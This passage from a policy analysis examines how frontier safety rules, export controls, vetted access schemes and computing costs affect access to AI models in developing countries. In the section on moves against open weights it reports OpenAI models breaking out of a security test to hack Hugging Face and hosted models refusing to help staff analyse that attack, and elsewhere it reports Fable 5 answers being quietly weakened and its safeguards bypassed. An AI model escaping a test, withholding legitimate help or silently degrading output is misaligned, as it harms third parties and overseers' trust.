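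Raschka's figure probably understates how much time gating gives defenders, because it counts from the day the public could use a closed model. If a developer gated a model for two months before selling it to everyone, and an open equivalent appeared 93 days after the public release, approved defenders would have had the model for about five months before the equivalent appeared.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". A large software company in the programme can use those months to find and fix flaws in its own products. A bank in Lusaka that is outside the programme still benefits if it runs that company's software and installs the fixes promptly. If it installs them late, Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that the published fixes could help an attacker break in. If a local contractor wrote the bank's payment system,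 perhaps nobody in the programme will ever check it.

### Countries with weaker defences

Released weights cross borders, so a model can harm a country that neither built nor approved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

Banks, mobile lenders and tax offices in developing countries could be among the easier targets if they have few security staff and update their software slowly. The evidence is mostly indirect. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people from 57 countries how well prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and note that the answers varied widely by region. The survey measured confidence rather than losses, and it didn't single out lenders or ministries. The British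 and American institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one success in their tests that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, a description that fits a rural lender better than a big international bank.

Safety researchers can cite this weakness as a reason to withhold the most capable models, since the people least able to repel an attack would suffer first, while advocates of open weights can cite it as a reason to publish them. The companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026 argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and a lender not admitted to any vetting programme can get such a model only by downloading it. The lender could then search its own systems for weaknesses without revealing them to a foreign company.

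Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did worse.

How much an open model helps the lender depends largely on what the lender lacks. If it has two good engineers and no budget, the model could help them find flaws they would otherwise miss. If it has nobody to install updates, finding more flaws will do it little good, and the model may still help the lender's attackers.

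### What the researchers offer instead of weights

Seger and colleagues wanted to keep as many of the benefits of openness as they could without publishing dangerous weights. They suggested giving researchers and auditors structured access, releasing models in stages, and involving more people in developing and governing AI. A broader version of the last idea is international benefit sharing, in which countries that lead in AI provide others with services, money or computing power. In terms of using, adapting and keeping a model, the proposals offer a ministry different things:

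| Proposal | Use | Adapt | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted users | Yes, after approval | Sometimes, on the supplier's servers | No |
| Staged release, early stages | Only for the groups admitted so far | Depends on the terms | No |
| Staged release ending in open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit sharing through hosted services | Yes, while the offer lasts | Sometimes | No |
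| Benefit sharing through money or computing power | Yes, with existing open models | Yes | Yes |

Safety researchers like hosted access for vetted users because the developer can still monitor the model and withdraw it. For the same reason, hosted access does not give a country AI sovereignty. Vetting can also be an obstacle, since a company can easily check a large customer it already knows, while a provincial hospital in Bangladesh may struggle to prove that it is a safe customer.

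Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could let credentialed researchers download the weights of some risky but scientifically valuable models, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. A university in Nairobi could then hold a copy of a model and adapt it. But each copy adds to the risk of a leak. Meta gave researchers case-by-case access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and according to Seger and colleagues, the weights leaked a week later.

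In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems before going further. A country outside the early groups has to wait, although the delay matters less while other developers keep publishing models only a few months behind. The country would lose more if the last stage never came. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will become too dangerous for any form of open release, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They accept this as a natural consequence of strong safety policy and think it may be the safest course, so for those models they partly concede what the advocates fear.

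Benefit sharing could partly make up for that loss, depending on what countries share. Free use of a hosted model would help nurses immediately, but the ministry would still depend on the supplier. Computing power would let its engineers adapt an existing open model and keep the result, though that model might lack the withheld model's abilities. A seat on an international oversight body would give the country some influence over release decisions, but it would not give the ministry a model to use.

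## What has cut off or limited access so far

Safety researchers have suggested alternatives to releasing model weights, but most are still proposals. Meanwhile, governments and companies have taken or announced several measures that affect access. This section lists those measures, along with the lack of computing power.

| Measure, and who decided it | Stated reason | In effect? | User in a developing country | Copy already downloaded |
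|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws: EU, California, New York | Severe risks from frontier models | EU and California, yes; New York from January 2027 | No direct loss | Keeps working |
| Project Glasswing: Anthropic | Hacking abilities | Since April 2026 | No access without approval | None exists, as Anthropic never published the weights |
| Order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: US Commerce Department | National security | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Lost both models | Other models keep working |
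| Sanctions on Chinese developers: US officials | Copying of American models | Threatened in July 2026 | Could lose later releases | Keeps working |
| Draft export controls: Chinese ministries | Misuse and national security | Registration only, since October 2026 | May need a licence for a private installation | Keeps working |
| Cap on chip exports: US government | National security | Rescinded in May 2025 | Would have limited large data centres | Keeps working |
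| Lack of computing power: nobody | None | Yes | Cannot run the largest models | Needs hardware to be of use |

### Safety laws

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all allow developers to publish weights.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), these developers have to assess risks, carry out adversarial tests and report incidents. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 93, the provision closest to a ban, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that refuses. The Commission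 has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

A withdrawal would apply to the EU market, so a ministry in Nairobi would lose the model only if the developer took it down everywhere. Developers can restrict access in the EU alone. Since 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that handle images have excluded people and companies based in the EU, after a dispute mainly about data protection, but users in Kenya could still download them.

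California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. A developer that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

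California's SB 53 gives the advocates' argument some support because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that publishes a limit on open releases can be fined for breaking it, though it may still rewrite the framework. The law did not cause Meta's limits, which the company adopted seven months before the law passed.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered open models and drew an intense backlash, according to Just Security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

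China has stricter rules than any of these. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that every AI service for the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment before launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. The review covers public services rather than weights, but the companies subject to it have also published many of the best open models, so checks before launch evidently don't have to end open release.

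### Project Glasswing and India's request

Anthropic's release policy has shut out far more people than these laws have. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, counted 12 partners with access, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations that Anthropic had not named. The US and British governments also had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU. "But the rest of the world is excluded," the commentary added.

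Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in about 15 countries. It is unclear how many of them are developing countries. Even if all were, the expansion would have left out more than 100 of the world's roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries.

*The Making of a Mythos*, from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, reports that the National Payments Corporation of India and the payments company Paytm asked both Anthropic and the US government for early access. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of banks and cybersecurity bodies to discuss the danger to India's financial system. But the US government had stopped Anthropic from adding organisations, at least for a time, for what IDSA calls strategic reasons. Only Anthropic's policy was a frontier safety rule, since the US government's refusal was more like an export control.

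IDSA doubts that access would have solved India's problem. The government wants sensitive data to stay in the country, which is hard to reconcile with letting a foreign company's model inspect the payment system. Indian institutions have also been slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before the attack, but many Indian computers still lacked it when the attack came. A long list of new flaws could overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

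Like other outsiders, India does benefit when widely used software is repaired. Mythos found 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox alone. Two security laboratories, Vidoc and AISLE, produced similar findings with cheaper public models, though less accurately. IDSA therefore suggests that India build security tools on its own models and use foreign open ones as a stopgap.

The limits on access to Mythos mattered less to people who did not want to look for software flaws. By early June, Anthropic was selling the general public Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. A ministry that wanted a better assistant for its nurses would therefore have waited about two months.

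Anthropic also limited the use of Fable 5 for research on language models, citing safety. At first it weakened the model's answers without telling the researchers, but after protests it agreed to tell them. Andrew Ng, who had signed the Joint Statement, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder possible competitors. Under this policy, a team in Kampala that trains a model for Ugandan languages could lose a useful research tool, even though the team hardly competes with Anthropic.

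### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

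Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method worked only in one narrow case, and that people could get similar results from models the government had not acted against, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls. A few American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 a week before anyone else.

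Because of the order, a clinic in Dakar that ran its assistant on Fable 5 would have had to use an older or rival model for nearly three weeks, while a clinic using a downloaded model would have been unaffected.

LeCun called the order medieval and repeated his comparison with the printing press at a trade fair in Paris. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He did not expect the order to have much effect in the end, and pointed out that many new Chinese models had open weights. Ng thought that Anthropic's talk of danger had made government controls more likely. He expected other countries to invest more in AI that nobody could switch off.

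The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as AI without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser read both releases as responses to Washington. Training a model takes longer than that, so the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing. Rio's release still shows a city in a developing country using open weights to avoid this kind of dependence.

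Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the order's most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the order should not be counted as a safety law. The act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Americans, like users in developing countries, lost access to the models for most of June.

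But safety researchers describe the same fear that led to the order, that people would get past the safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure and wants a transparent process set out in law. Under such a law, officials in Washington could still cut off the clinic in Dakar, but they would have to give reasons, which Anthropic could contest.

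The US government also limited access that month by making a request, without issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 and give the model only to vetted partners at first. Altman said the process was not "optimal".

### Moves against open weights

Governments that want to control open models have to act against the publisher, preferably before publication.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions or place Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. The stated grievance was the theft of American technology. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

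Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites an anonymous source close to the administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. If true, this would support LeCun's suspicions, but the claim rests on that one source.

Uren opposes a ban and gives an example of the harm it could do. In July some OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face's staff asked hosted models to analyse the attack, safeguards led to refusals because the models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A hospital in Dhaka could face the same refusals during an attack, and would need to have a model already downloaded.

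Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed a law against importing any AI model from China, including open ones. The law would apply to Americans, so people in Dhaka could still download the models from a Chinese website.

Beijing could do more to limit the supply of open models, because Chinese companies publish so many of the leading ones. In July 2026 the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank behind the Sovereign AI Index.

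The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. According to state media quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), it would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

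The commerce ministry explained how this would affect foreign users in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a set of answers to journalists:

- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls.
- A company that wanted to open-source restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence.
- Hosted access to a restricted model, through an app, a website or a direct connection to the developer's servers, would need no licence.
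- Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would need one, which would be automatic if the Chinese company used its own overseas cloud.

A ministry in Hanoi could therefore keep its copy of Qwen and rent any Chinese model it liked. It might have to wait for Beijing's permission before a Chinese company could install an unpublished, restricted model on its own servers. That would favour renting models over keeping copies, which is the opposite of what advocates of AI sovereignty want. However, China's commerce ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and support for the Global South.

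CNAS introduced its commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by saying the draft could mark a shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Even an automatic licence is a requirement, and officials could later make it harder to get. They would also have to decide whether a general model that is good at writing malicious code counts as banned technology.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared until a final list takes effect. Releases continued in the meantime. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public within a week of the draft. According to the state-media account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models.

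### Computing power, electricity and skills

Even if no government restricted open models, many ministries could not run the best ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the risk consultancy AKE's briefing *China* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a ministry would need at least 18 of them, without allowing for the memory needed to process users' questions. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $450,000. At full load they would draw about 12.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

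Smaller models are far easier to run. One with 4 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs about 2 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A rural clinic could use it offline, though the model's answers to difficult questions would be worse.

Electricity is a more basic problem. According to the International Energy Agency, about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none. Even with hosted access, nurses still need a charged phone and a connection. Computing power is also scarce. The UN Development Programme has reported that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI practitioners have as much as they need.

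Skills are harder to measure. IDSA found that critical institutions in India often don't know all the software they run and lack the staff to respond when someone finds a flaw, even though the country has one of the world's largest software industries. A smaller country's tax office is unlikely to be better prepared, and running its own AI model would add to the work.

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion, or about $2 billion a day. In 2024, India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI mission.

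Export controls can make such shortages worse. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Brazil and Kenya, at roughly 50,000 per country through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

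The 50,000-chip cap could have held back a national data centre in India, but it would not have stopped a ministry from buying 18 chips to run Kimi K3. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The end of the rule changed little for most low-income countries, which could not have afforded anywhere near 50,000 chips.

US chip controls on China, which are separate from frontier safety rules, may have helped developing countries get access to AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* argues that Beijing cannot match American hardware, so it compensates by releasing models for developers around the world to improve.
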